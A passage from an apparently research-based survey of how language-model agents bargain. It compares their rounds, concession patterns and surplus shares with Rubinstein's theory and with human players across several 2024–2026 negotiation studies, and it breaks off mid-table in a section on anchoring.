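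Two examples in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiation agents, show that the number of rounds reveals little about how well a seller did. In one, Google's Gemma 4 could accept as little as 43.6 for an item, and the buyer would pay up to 72.7. Gemma opened at 75, dropped to 68 and reached a deal in two rounds, getting 84 percent of the surplus. In the other, GPT-5.4 lowered its price in small steps from 55 to 34.9 and closed at 29.72 after seven rounds. The benchmark gives this seller a score of about zero, as if it had conceded everything. But the example lists reservation prices of 17.8 for the seller and 29.7 for the buyer, which would mean that the seller got the whole surplus. Either the score or the prices must be wrong, and we can't tell which from the long series of concessions.

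### Three rounds instead of one

Liang and Xu's supply-contract games provide the best evidence of slow agreement, because their equilibrium gives an exact benchmark. In self-play, the nine models took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium.

| δ of buyer | δ of seller | Rounds in equilibrium | Rounds the agents took | Surplus lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 3.39 | 21% |
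| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 3.09 | 32% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 2.63 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 2.82 | 30% |

The last column shows the surplus lost to discounting, as a percentage of the largest possible surplus. This is the "21–34%" in Liang and Xu's abstract. The loss from delay alone averaged 29 percent. They also report an average total loss of 33.8 percent, which includes failed deals and badly chosen quantities. Even equilibrium play would lose almost 4 percent, since some buyers with low demand have to wait a round to show it.

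The agents bargained longest when delay reduced their payoffs least, although in equilibrium discount factors change the terms of the deal and not the number of rounds. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from both the prompt and the payoffs, the average number of rounds rose from 3.39 to 4.02, and the share of games that ended in the first round fell from 8.5 to 4.3 percent. The agents evidently treat a discount factor as a reason to hurry. It is less clear whether they work out how much another round would reduce their payoffs, because the new prompt also dropped every other mention of patience and time pressure.

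Private information explains little of the extra bargaining. Buyers who made the opening offer asked for 78 units on average when demand was high and 42 when it was low, so the first offer usually told the seller which level of demand the buyer faced. The two sides still haggled over the price for about two more rounds. Sellers who opened proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand, which suited neither kind of buyer. Their games took no longer than those in which the buyer opened, although the poorly matched offers should have slowed them down.

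The three flagship models negotiated for an average of 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the three weaker baseline models. Liang and Xu think the stronger models use the extra rounds to search for better terms. Before discounting for delay, the flagships realised 98.9 percent of the possible surplus and the baseline models 91.0 percent. After discounting, both groups realised about 65 percent, because the loss from the extra rounds offset the gain from better contracts.

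By contrast, raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high shortened its average game from 2.95 rounds to 2.53 and increased the surplus left after discounting from 71 to 79 percent. Most of the improvement came between low and medium effort.

### Does holding out pay?

Liang and Xu report one case in which a stronger seller held out longer and earned more. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, deals took an average of 2.46 rounds and GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931. When the roles were reversed, deals took 2.03 rounds and GPT-5-mini earned $680. These profits are before discounting, but with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, waiting another 0.43 rounds would reduce a seller's profit by only about 4 percent.

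Reversing the roles changes the buyer as well as the seller, however. A cleaner comparison keeps the buyer the same:

| Buyer | Seller | Rounds | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | $926 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 2.03 | $680 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 2.46 | $931 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 2.43 | $777 |

The stronger seller earned about $250 more than the weaker seller when GPT-5.2 was the buyer, but it also took more rounds. With GPT-5-mini as the buyer, it earned about $150 more in almost the same number of rounds, so holding out longer can't explain that gain.

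In games between GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the slower seller earned less. GPT-5.2 took 3.80 rounds to sell and earned $711, while Gemini took 2.79 rounds and earned $843. But the number of rounds depends on both agents, so a long negotiation may mean only that the buyer was slow to concede.

### Describing a series of offers

To separate the timing of concessions from their size, researchers fit a curve to each side's offers. Work on automated negotiation has long used a power law. For a buyer, it looks like this:

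p(t) = p_min + (p_max − p_min) · t^(1/e)

Here t is the fraction of the available time that has passed, p_min is where the buyer starts, and p_max is the most she will pay. The exponent e determines when she concedes. Suppose she starts at $225,000 and will go up to $235,000. If e is 1, she raises her offer steadily and reaches $230,000 halfway through. If e is 2, she concedes early and is already at about $232,100 by then. If e is 0.5, she concedes late and has only reached $227,500. (*LLM Rationalis?* attaches the labels for early and late conceders to the wrong values of e, at least if t is elapsed time.)

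A power law can't describe someone who holds firm, gives way and then holds firm again. *LLM Rationalis?* therefore uses an S-shaped curve, the hyperbolic tangent:

y(x) = d + b · tanh(a·x − c)

In this formula, x is the turn and y is the offer. Since tanh runs from −1 to 1, the offers run between d − b and d + b. The middle of the range is d, and b is half its width. A larger a, ignoring its sign, means a more abrupt move, and the steepest part of the curve comes at turn c/a. The researchers fit one curve to the buyer's offers and another to the seller's, then calculate two indices:

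burstiness = |a| · b, after rescaling both to between 0 and 1

Concession-Rigidity Index = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| · T)

Burstiness measures an agent's fastest rate of concession. Because of the rescaling, its values don't correspond to dollar amounts and are useful only for comparing negotiations within the study.

The Concession-Rigidity Index is the share of a negotiation's T turns that fall outside the period of rapid concession. That period is the steep part of the curve, between its two sharpest bends, and lasts 1.32/|a| turns. In a five-turn negotiation, an a of 1 gives an index of 0.74, meaning the agent made most of its concessions in one short burst. An a of 0.3 gives 0.12, meaning it conceded steadily throughout.

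The rigidity index doesn't measure toughness, despite its name. Its formula doesn't include b, so a seller who drops the price by $10,000 in one jump can score the same as one who drops it by $100. The fits are also rough, because a negotiation of five or six turns gives very few points to fit a curve with four parameters.

### A house sale

*LLM Rationalis?* applies these measures to the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller's reservation price is $225,000 and the buyer's is $235,000. The human data come from an earlier experiment with the same house. The researchers ran 100 self-play negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models. The table shows the results when the two sides could talk freely.

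| Bargainers | Median price | Seller's share of surplus | Average turns | Sellers' rigidity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 5.6 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | 6.2 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | 5.8 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 5.0 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 5.3 | 0.74 |

The models took about as many turns as people did, but their sellers got much less. GPT-4o-mini's sellers had the highest rigidity index in the table, above even the human sellers. They conceded in a short burst, but by so much that they typically sold at the lowest price they could accept, leaving the whole surplus to the buyer.

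One reason is that some sellers told the buyer their reservation price early, against their instructions. Results were similar when the agents could exchange only numbers, with median prices between $225,000 and $228,000. But in self-play the same model is also the buyer, and a buyer who pays $225,000 has done as well as possible, so the model doesn't have a general tendency to concede.

The buyers may have kept offering around $225,000 partly because they were following instructions. The buyer prompts the researchers print, which come from a follow-up experiment, give that amount as the buyer's "target price". The researchers instead interpret the offers as a failure to judge the other side's position.

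The follow-up experiment varied how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. In one version, the seller had plenty of interest and no need to hurry. In another, there was a recession and the seller wanted to sell "come what may". With details of the house in the prompt, the median price was the same in both versions for three of the four models: $232,500 for GPT-4.1-mini, $235,000 for GPT-4.1-nano and $225,000 for GPT-4o-mini. With o4-mini, the desperate seller got more ($235,000) than the relaxed one ($226,300), the opposite of what one would expect.

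The details of the house affected GPT-4.1-mini's prices more than either side's urgency did. Without those details, its median price was $225,000 in all six versions of the experiment; with them, it was between $230,000 and $233,800. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that an agent can bargain for as long as a person would and still barely respond to urgency.

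### What the winners of a tournament did

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* tests stronger models. Before training smaller ones by reinforcement learning, the researchers ran a tournament between five leading models of 2025. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller named a price first, and the two sides had up to ten rounds. The table shows the results for the 400 products that had a price both sides could accept.

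| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as buyer | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 got the largest share in both roles and still closed the most deals. It differed most clearly from the other four models in its opening offer as a seller, which averaged 3.04 times its reservation price. The others opened at about twice theirs.

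After that opening, o3 conceded faster than any other seller. A seller's concession rate here is how much it lowers its price each round, as a fraction of the gap between its last offer and its reservation price. The rate was 0.55 for o3 and 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second-best seller.

A seller who concedes at a higher rate can still be asking for more after two concessions if they opened at a higher price. Suppose two sellers each have a reservation price of $100. One opens at $304 and gives up 55 percent of the gap between the asking price and the reservation price each time, so they ask for $192 and then $141. The other opens at $210 and gives up 43 percent of the gap each time, so they ask for $163 and then $136.

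As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model, at a rate of 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, at 0.67, yet it got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

Flash also had the shortest negotiations as a buyer, averaging 5.7 rounds, while o3 averaged 6.5 as a buyer and 6.9 as a seller. The study calls this average "temporal patience", but nothing in the tournament loses value over time, so it measures only how long a model holds out. The average also includes negotiations that ended when one side walked away. Flash's negotiations may have been short partly because more of them ended that way, in which case its low average would be a result of failure as well as a possible cause.

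Some agents conceded beyond their own limits. For the other 200 products, no price was acceptable to both sides, so the right result was no deal. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its reservation price in 11.5 percent of these games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. When o3 played against itself, the seller never went below its reservation price.

The tournament doesn't prove that a high opening causes better results. It compares only five models, and o3 may have had other advantages. The prompt also told every agent to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions, so the differences partly reflect how well each model followed that advice.

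### How falling prices sort buyers

The researchers explain o3's success as price discrimination, which means getting buyers to pay different prices according to how much they value the item. In the example above, the asking price falls from $304 to $192 to $141. If two buyers value the item at $250 and $150, and each buys as soon as the price falls below her value, the first pays $192 and the second pays $141. A seller who had to set a single price could charge $192 and lose the second buyer, or charge $141 and earn $51 less from the first.

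But the first buyer would also do better by waiting for $141. In theory, a seller can screen buyers by lowering the price only if the buyers lose something by waiting. In the tournament, their only reasons to accept early were the ten-round limit and the risk that the seller would walk away.

The sorting may therefore have depended largely on the buyers' habits. o3 took 88 percent of the surplus when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68 percent when selling to itself. The products were the same, so differences in their value can't easily explain the gap. A buyer that quickly raises its offers gives the seller a reason to keep asking for more, whatever the buyer's actual limit is.

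*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) gives more direct evidence on the size of early concessions. It uses a different kind of game, in which one agent holds money and another tries to persuade it to hand some over. Holders whose first concession was $5 or less went on to give everything away in only 4 percent of games. The timing of the first concession mattered much less. Holders who first conceded on the first turn lost 38.5 percent on average, compared with 41.6 percent for those who first conceded later.

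Agents that refused more often on the first turn still gave away much less overall (rank correlation −0.75). The researchers measured refusals in half of each agent's games and losses in the other half, because using the same games for both could have created a correlation. Early refusers probably did better because many of them kept refusing. Refusing early seems to help when the agent keeps refusing, but not when it only delays the first concession by a few turns.

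### An early study with private values

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (2024), Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues at Google had already tried to infer patience from bargaining. They had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra negotiate the sale of an item without knowing each other's reservation prices. The agents made a deal in about 92 percent of the games where one was possible, at prices fairly close to the midpoint on average.

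Two sample conversations show why holding out is risky. In both, the seller could accept as little as $1,000 and the buyer could pay up to $1,100. The buyer offered $1,050, and the seller asked for $1,200. In one conversation, the buyer refused, the seller came down to $1,100, and the buyer accepted, so the seller got the whole $100 surplus. In the other, the buyer ended the conversation and both got nothing.

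Deng and colleagues also ran games with complete information. They told the agents to be either patient or quick, without giving them discount factors, then used Rubinstein's formula to infer the discount factor (δ) from the prices. When the agents were told to be quick, the seller, who moved first, got 78 percent of the surplus, which implies a δ of 0.28 if both players are equally patient. When they were told to be patient, the seller got 63 percent, which implies a δ of 0.59.

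These numbers depend on the agents having played the equilibrium. Otherwise, they just restate the seller's share. If the agents did play it, even those told to be patient discounted payoffs by 41 percent per round, although the prompt didn't say how much value payoffs would lose with delay. The study shows that instructions to hurry can change the price, but it doesn't establish that the model has a discount factor.

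### Deadlines on a clock

Real deadlines are often set in minutes or days, and a language model has no clock unless the system around it provides one. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested how agents negotiate under time limits measured in seconds. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a version of the model OpenAI used in ChatGPT, played a hiring manager and a job candidate who had to agree on several issues, such as salary and vacation, within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute, and both agents knew this.

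When the agents learned the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, or 4 percent. When each message came with the number of seconds left, they reached a deal in 97 of 300, or 32 percent.

The countdown hardly changed what the agents offered. First offers had about the same combined value to the two sides with or without it, and the conversations were about equally long. But for equally good offers under the same deadline, the odds of acceptance were more than six times as high with the countdown. Without it, agents kept bargaining over offers they might otherwise have accepted, until time ran out.

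When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a length of time, agents using the same model reached a deal in 98 to 100 percent of negotiations. In the timed condition without a countdown, they exchanged 6.7 messages on average, more than they needed when they knew they had only five. The two tests aren't perfectly matched, because a message limit doesn't require an agent to estimate time or keep its messages short. But the result makes it unlikely that the agents were incapable of reaching a deal.

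Sehgal and colleagues also replaced the countdown with a line telling the agents that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. The line had no numbers and was the same on every turn, yet it produced more deals than the countdown. The agents seem to have needed to be told to act on the deadline as much as they needed information about it.

In later tests, the researchers told agents to estimate the remaining time themselves before each move. The results depended on the model:

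| Model | Limit given once | Told to estimate the time | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

For all three models, repeating the original time limit on every turn helped less than the countdown did, and it didn't help GPT-5-mini at all.

The countdown had a statistically significant effect in only five of the ten model configurations in the original experiment. Some of the others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached almost no deals with or without it, so their results show little about the effect of seeing the time. A second scenario was so difficult that the countdown raised the deal rate only from zero to between 3 and 5 percent, even with the longer time limits.

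The effect also depends on how tight the deadline is. When Sehgal and colleagues removed the simulated speaking time and set a limit of 30 seconds, the countdown raised the deal rate from 1 to 84 percent. With two minutes or more, nearly all negotiations ended in a deal with or without the countdown.

The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would do better after hearing a time limit only once. In older laboratory studies, people made more concessions near a deadline and many agreements came just before it, but participants in such studies can often see a clock.

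Extra reasoning can also use up the time available for bargaining. In Liang and Xu's games, where thinking time carried no penalty, more reasoning led GPT-5.2 to agree in fewer rounds. In timed negotiations, the small model Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off reached a deal in 31 percent of those without a countdown. With reasoning turned on, it wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message, ran out of time after very few turns and reached no deals.

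## How do models and people bargain with each other?

In the experiment closest to Rubinstein's theory, people and a language model bargained similarly. Both offered the other side about 40 points out of 100, although the equilibrium offer is 16, and both sometimes refused an offer and then proposed terms worth less to them than the offer they had refused. In negotiations with more talk and no penalty for delay, the results depend on the game. GPT-5 did better than business students when they haggled over a price, but not when they negotiated the terms of a job.

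Some studies have a person bargain with a model. Others have people and models play the same game in separate groups, which shows how their habits differ but not how either would respond to the other.

### The Osaka experiment

Fu and colleagues had 78 people play their three-stage game at the University of Osaka in March 2026. The discount factors were 0.6 for the first mover and 0.4 for the second. Each person played ten rounds and drew a new role each round.

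The participants formed three groups of 26. The first group bargained with each other. The second bargained with GPT-5.4 and knew it. The third also bargained with GPT-5.4, but chance determined whether each participant was paid for her own points or for points the model had earned in the same role against someone else. Points that a participant left to the model could therefore become another participant's pay.

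The players exchanged only numbers. The model's prompt contained the rules and an instruction to earn as many points as possible. The model had a record of the current round but not of earlier ones. People's pay depended on one round drawn at random. Before playing, they had to pass a quiz that included a question about disadvantageous counteroffers. They had to work out how much a player who has refused 20 points must ask for in the next stage for the refusal to make sense. The answer is at least 50, because 0.4 × 50 = 20.

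| | Person against person | Person against model | Model's points may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 130 | 260 | 260 |
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Opening offers of exactly 50 by people | 27 of 130 | 9 of 130 | 11 of 130 |
| Offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Games settled in stage 1 | 88.5% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| Games without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
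| Average points of people moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average points of people moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

Theory predicts that the first mover gets 84 percent of the points in equilibrium. People who moved first got 57.5 percent of the points paid out when they played another person and 62.4 percent when they played the model.

### What the model did

GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in 128 of 130 games with the second group and in 125 of 130 with the third.

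A first mover who is unsure how the other side thinks might reasonably offer 40. It is the lowest offer that a player who cares only about points can never gain by refusing, because even all 100 points in stage 2 would be worth only 40 to her.

However, the model gave a different reason when Fu and colleagues used the same prompt in a follow-up and asked it to explain its offer. In a typical answer, it wrote that the other player could get at most 16 points by refusing, all in stage 3, so any offer of 17 or more should be enough, and 40 would make acceptance attractive. This explanation leaves out stage 2, where the other player makes the proposal. It reaches the equilibrium number only because 100 × 0.16 in stage 3 happens to equal 40 × 0.4 in stage 2.

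Asking for an explanation also changed the offers. The model offered 40 in 75 percent of the 260 follow-up answers and made the equilibrium offer of 16 in 10 percent. In the experiment, it had offered 16 only once in 260 games. The model's strong tendency to offer 40 thus depends on the prompt.

When people made the opening offer, the model accepted 84 percent of the time. It refused 41 offers, and in 40 of those cases it then proposed terms worth less to it than the offer it had refused.

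For example, a person offers the model 30 points. The model refuses and proposes 60 for the person and 40 for itself. In stage 2 the model's points keep only 0.4 of their value, so its 40 points are worth 16, less than the 30 it turned down.

This is a disadvantageous counteroffer, because the model loses 14 points even if the person accepts its proposal immediately. It contradicts the theory's third prediction, that nobody refuses an offer worth more than what they would get by waiting.

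The counteroffer of 60 is the equilibrium offer for stage 2. The model's mistake is rejecting the 30 offered in stage 1, possibly because it sometimes compares that 30 with the 40 it would keep in stage 2 without discounting the 40.

The follow-up fits this explanation. In it, the model received every possible offer from 0 to 100, a hundred times each. It accepted nearly all offers from about 39 upward and became less likely to accept as offers fell below that, although it should have accepted anything above 16. The table shows four of these offers. The last column gives the average a person could expect from making each offer, if he accepts the model's usual counteroffer of 60 whenever it refuses.

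| Offer to the model | Model accepts | Model's loss if it refuses and asks for 40 | Person's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 8 | 48 |
| 30 | 62% | 14 | 57 |
| 34 | 84% | 18 | 61 |
| 38 | 98% | 22 | 61 |

A person who opened with the equilibrium offer of 16 would have done badly against this model. The best opening offer was in the mid to upper thirties, which is about what people offered.

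The model's refusals probably can't be explained as a way to teach people to offer more. Each person played the model ten times, but the model had no record of earlier rounds, and its instructions mentioned only the current game. People's opening offers also fell, by about one point per round across all three groups combined.

These results come from GPT-5.4 at its default settings, without extra reasoning. More reasoning might reduce the mistakes, since it shortened GPT-5.2's negotiations in Liang and Xu's supply-contract games.

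### What the people did

People offered the model 3.5 points less than they offered each other, and they proposed an even split a third as often. Fu and colleagues conclude that people care less about being fair to a machine. There is some evidence against this, because the average offer stayed at 38 when the payment rule allowed the model's points to go to another participant, even though a generous person would then have had a reason to offer more.

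A second explanation is that people learned what the model would accept. A selfish player who knew this would have offered 34 to 38 points under either payment rule. In the survey afterward, people who had faced the model were somewhat more likely to report looking for the other side's minimum, though the difference was only marginally significant. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't separate them.

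People refused unequal offers about as often from the model as from each other. In the second group, they refused the model's opening offer 18 times, and every time their own next proposal was worth less money to them than the offer they had refused. Among human pairs, this was true of 11 refusals out of 15. The difference is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence of how people feel about machines. The model nearly always offered 40, and a second mover can't propose anything worth more than 40 to herself, so almost anyone who refused the model's offer would go on to propose less for herself.

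People who moved second against the model earned 36.7 points on average. Most of them took the 40 points they were offered, so the 18 who refused must have ended up with about 15 points each instead of 40. They typically asked to keep 80 points and leave the model about 20. That share would have been worth only 12 points to the model, which could do better by waiting.

These people had passed a quiz on the calculation they seem to have ignored when they refused, so at least some of them probably knew what they would lose by refusing and refused anyway. Ochs and Roth saw the same behavior in the 1980s and took it as a sign that people dislike unfair treatment. The model's refusals look the same in the data, but it was instructed to earn points and seldom mentioned fairness when explaining its offers, so similar choices by a person and a model may have quite different causes.

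Bargaining with the model was also less likely to fail. Among human pairs, only one of the 15 games that went beyond the first stage ended with a deal in the second, compared with 45 of 62 in the two groups that faced the model. Much of this difference is probably because the model tended to offer 60 in the second stage, which left the person with nothing to gain by refusing.

### When a person may get the model's points

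The new payment rule had its clearest effect on how often people accepted the model's unequal opening offers. They accepted 86.0 percent of these offers when the model's points were worthless to everyone. Under the new rule, another participant might receive the points, so refusing an offer could deprive that person of money, and people accepted 97.6 percent.

The rule also halved the chance that a participant's own points would count toward her pay. She therefore had less expected pay to lose by refusing an offer, which should have made acceptance less common, so this change can't explain the increase.

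The evidence is limited, however, because the percentages are based on only 18 refusals in one group and 3 in the other. Each group had 26 people who each answered several offers, so a few stubborn participants could account for much of the difference. The effect is still statistically significant when Fu and colleagues allow for repeated answers from the same person, but less strongly so. Of the 26 participants under the new rule, 15 reported that it had not influenced their decisions much.

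Most agents in commerce bargain on behalf of a person or company, so the third group is closer to real use than the second. A seller's agent might get better terms if buyers think of the seller rather than the software. But the participants knew that another person like themselves could benefit, and they might care less about a large retailer's profits.

In the Osaka experiment, people and the model both deviated far from the game's equilibrium, and in the same direction. The experiment used only one pair of discount factors, so it can't show whether either adjusts its terms to patience.

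### Business students against GPT-5

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 against people who had just completed a negotiation course at an American business school. The two sides had up to six rounds of free conversation, and neither knew what the other would get without a deal.

In the first scenario, the student sold a property to GPT-5, with $200,000 of surplus to divide between them. GPT-5 got 60.3 percent of the surplus on average over 68 deals. In half of the games, it wrote private notes on the other side's priorities and planned each move in advance. Its share averaged 62 percent with the notes and planning and 58 percent without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

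In the second scenario, a recruiter and a candidate negotiated seven terms of a job, and they could increase the surplus by trading terms that mattered more to one side than to the other. GPT-5, which always had the notes this time, got 46.2 percent of the surplus over 40 deals. The students' lead is not statistically significant. With 40 deals, the study could reliably detect a medium-sized difference but not a small one, so either side may still have a small advantage.

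The first result is also less certain because the student was always the seller. Zhu and colleagues never had two students negotiate the property sale with each other. If the scenario favors buyers, a student buyer might also have got 60 percent. In the job negotiation, where students played both roles, the model's advantage disappeared. The change of role may not be the only reason, because the students had also just had a lesson on negotiating several issues at once.

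Both averages exclude failed negotiations (7 of 89 in the first scenario and 4 of 55 in the second). An agent that pushes hard can get a larger share of the deals it closes but lose other deals, and these averages don't reflect those losses.

The students also had limited money at stake. They earned course credit and personal feedback, and completing a deal entered them in a $200 lottery, but negotiating better terms did not increase their pay.

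GPT-5 may not be typical of other models. In the benchmark's games between models, it closed 96 percent of its deals and calculated its own payoff correctly 99.6 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 calculated its payoff correctly only 5.4 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the final terms in the required format in only 68 percent of its games, and it often failed because it added comments to an otherwise correct answer. In about 5 percent of cases, ERNIE-4.5 did worse than it would have by walking away. A firm that read only the results against students would miss these failures.

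### Online players against an older model

GLEE has the largest set of games between people and a model. Shapira and colleagues recruited 3,405 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to play against Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024. The players divided money, haggled over the price of a product, or played a persuasion game.

The researchers used a regression to estimate how much a player's identity adds to its gain after accounting for the rules and the opponent. The estimate for Gemini 1.5 Flash in the same role is zero.

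| Game and role | People | The other 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money, moves first | +6.6 | −6.9 to +1.4 |
| Dividing money, moves second | −17.1 | −1.5 to +2.6 |
| Price haggling, seller | −26.6 | +2.1 to +4.0 |
| Price haggling, buyer | −14.5 | +2.9 to +5.3 |

People did better than every model when they made the first proposal in the division game, and worse than every model in the other three roles. Shapira and colleagues suggest that opening offers strongly influence people. The correlation between the first mover's opening offer and final payoff was 0.63 when the model moved first against a person, and 0.18 when a person moved first against the model.

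Those correlations may have a simpler explanation. If the other side accepts an opening offer immediately, the offer and the final payoff are the same number, and people may just have accepted first offers more often than the model did. They could have done so because the offer influenced them or because they wanted to finish.

These participants had reason to want to finish, since holding out for a slightly better offer might earn them only a cent or two more. The researchers paid out $2,245 in total, or about 66 cents per participant, and one of the bargaining games promised an average bonus of 15 cents. The participants in Osaka, by comparison, earned an average of 2,324 yen for an hour in a laboratory.

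The comparison with the models is also uneven because the models played against 13 opponents, while people played only against Gemini 1.5 Flash. The regression assumes that a given opponent changes every player's result by the same amount, but Shapira and colleagues found that a model's results depend strongly on its opponent. People's gains as first movers may therefore reflect how easily Gemini 1.5 Flash conceded to them. The estimates also average over many discount factors, so they don't show whether either side took patience into account.

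In GLEE, people did poorly at price haggling both as buyers and as sellers, and the business students also got the smaller share when they sold a property. Weak bargaining could explain both results, but the poor gains in GLEE may have another cause. In many of its haggling games, the seller values the product at least as much as the buyer does, so the right result is no sale. The average gain doesn't distinguish weak bargaining from missing good deals or accepting bad ones.

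### Supply contracts

Chen and Huang's *Haggling with a Bot* (2026) studies contracts closer to those that firms negotiate. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, human retailers bargained over a wholesale price and a quantity with language models acting as suppliers. In most conditions, the outcomes resembled those of earlier experiments between people. The models obtained higher prices in one case, when the retailer carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

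If that result holds, a model's advantage over a person depends on the form of the negotiation as much as on the model. Free conversation may help a retailer explain why the risk should lower the price. However, the comparison with earlier experiments is indirect because they had different participants.

Kirshner and colleagues (2026) used a similar game but put models on both sides. They describe the work in *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior*, an article on the website of Interlake Mecalux, a warehouse-equipment company. In each of eight groups, three models acted as suppliers and three as retailers. The researchers compared the prices, quantities and profits with those of people in a 2021 experiment by Davis and Hyndman. The outcomes were broadly similar, although the models were more willing to close a deal. The study did not test bargaining between people and models.

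### The same total from different trades

People and models can reach similar outcomes even when they bargain very differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a trading game in which three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. The other colors are worth different amounts to different players, and each player knows only their own values. On each of nine turns, one player offers some chips of one color for some of another, and either of the other two players can accept. At the end, players keep whatever value they have gained.

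The researchers had 216 people play in groups of three for real money. They then ran the same games, with the same chips and values, using groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or a purpose-built program. The program estimates what the other players' chips are worth to them, updates its estimates after each acceptance or refusal, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

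The program's groups achieved 74 to 80 percent of the largest possible surplus, depending on the number of colors. People and GPT-4o achieved 54 to 69 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 percent. By this measure, GPT-4o and people seem to perform about equally well. In the three-color game, for example, GPT-4o reached 62 percent and people reached 59 percent.

People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered, while the models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five for one. Many of the models' proposals would have left them worse off, and other models usually accepted their offers. The program asked for more chips than it offered, and its proposals were often refused.

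An example shows why the total doesn't reveal any of this. Suppose a red chip is worth 30 cents to the proposer and 90 cents to another player, and the proposer offers five of them for green chips:

| Green chips asked for | Proposer's gain | Other player's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (more like the models) | −$0.50 | $3.50 | $3.00 |
| 5 (more like people) | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| 8 (more like the program) | $2.50 | $0.50 | $3.00 |

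Green chips are worth the same to everyone, so the total depends only on how many red chips change hands. A group of generous traders can therefore do as well as a group of demanding ones, since each member gives value away on her own turn and gets some back on someone else's. *LLM Rationalis?* also found that models can resemble people outwardly but agree to different terms. In its house sale, models took about as many turns as people, but their sellers got far less.

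The example also suggests that in a mixed group, a model that offers five chips for two would give more value to people who ask for even trades than it would get back. Qian and colleagues never mixed their groups, so this remains a prediction. People might also behave differently if they knew they were trading with a model, as people in Osaka seem to have done.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer models create more surplus when they negotiate with copies of themselves. In another job negotiation in *PieArena*, 23 pairs of students achieved 87 percent of the possible surplus on average. In self-play, GPT-5 achieved 96 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75 percent. When the models had the private notes and planning, none did significantly worse than the students. Like Qian and colleagues' totals, these figures don't show how hard each side bargained.

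Qian and colleagues also checked each game for missed opportunities. The language models had often traded away chips early that they needed for a better trade later. The purpose-built program asked for more each time, and it could seldom have done better than the trades that others accepted. Chips in this game keep their full value to the end, so a player who waits for a better offer loses only some of the nine turns.

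## Do models use what they know, or follow the opening offer?

Language model agents often settle near the first offer, and they gain less than they could from knowing what the other side wants. Both patterns have exceptions. In a simple price game where both sides have full information, some recent models use their advantage almost as fully as theory allows.

### Anchoring is different from moving first

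Anchoring is the effect of an early number on later offers and the final terms, beyond what a bargainer can learn from it. A seller with a high cost tends to ask a high price, so a sensible buyer may learn something from the price and raise her offer. Anchoring is any effect the price has on her offer beyond that.

The first mover has an advantage in Rubinstein's game because delay makes a deal worth less to both players. Whoever proposes first can keep what the other side would lose by waiting a round. In the earlier bicycle example, with reservation prices of $200 and $300, two players with a δ of 0.5 agree on $267 when the seller opens and $233 when the buyer does. With a δ of 0.9, the two prices are $253 and $247. The difference disappears as δ approaches 1.

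In this theory, asking for more doesn't help. If δ is 0.9 and the seller opens at $400, the buyer refuses and offers $247, just as she would have after an opening of $300. The seller has lost a round and about $5. An anchored buyer behaves differently. Suppose her final price rises by a quarter of any increase in the opening price:

| Change in the experiment | Rubinstein's theory | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|
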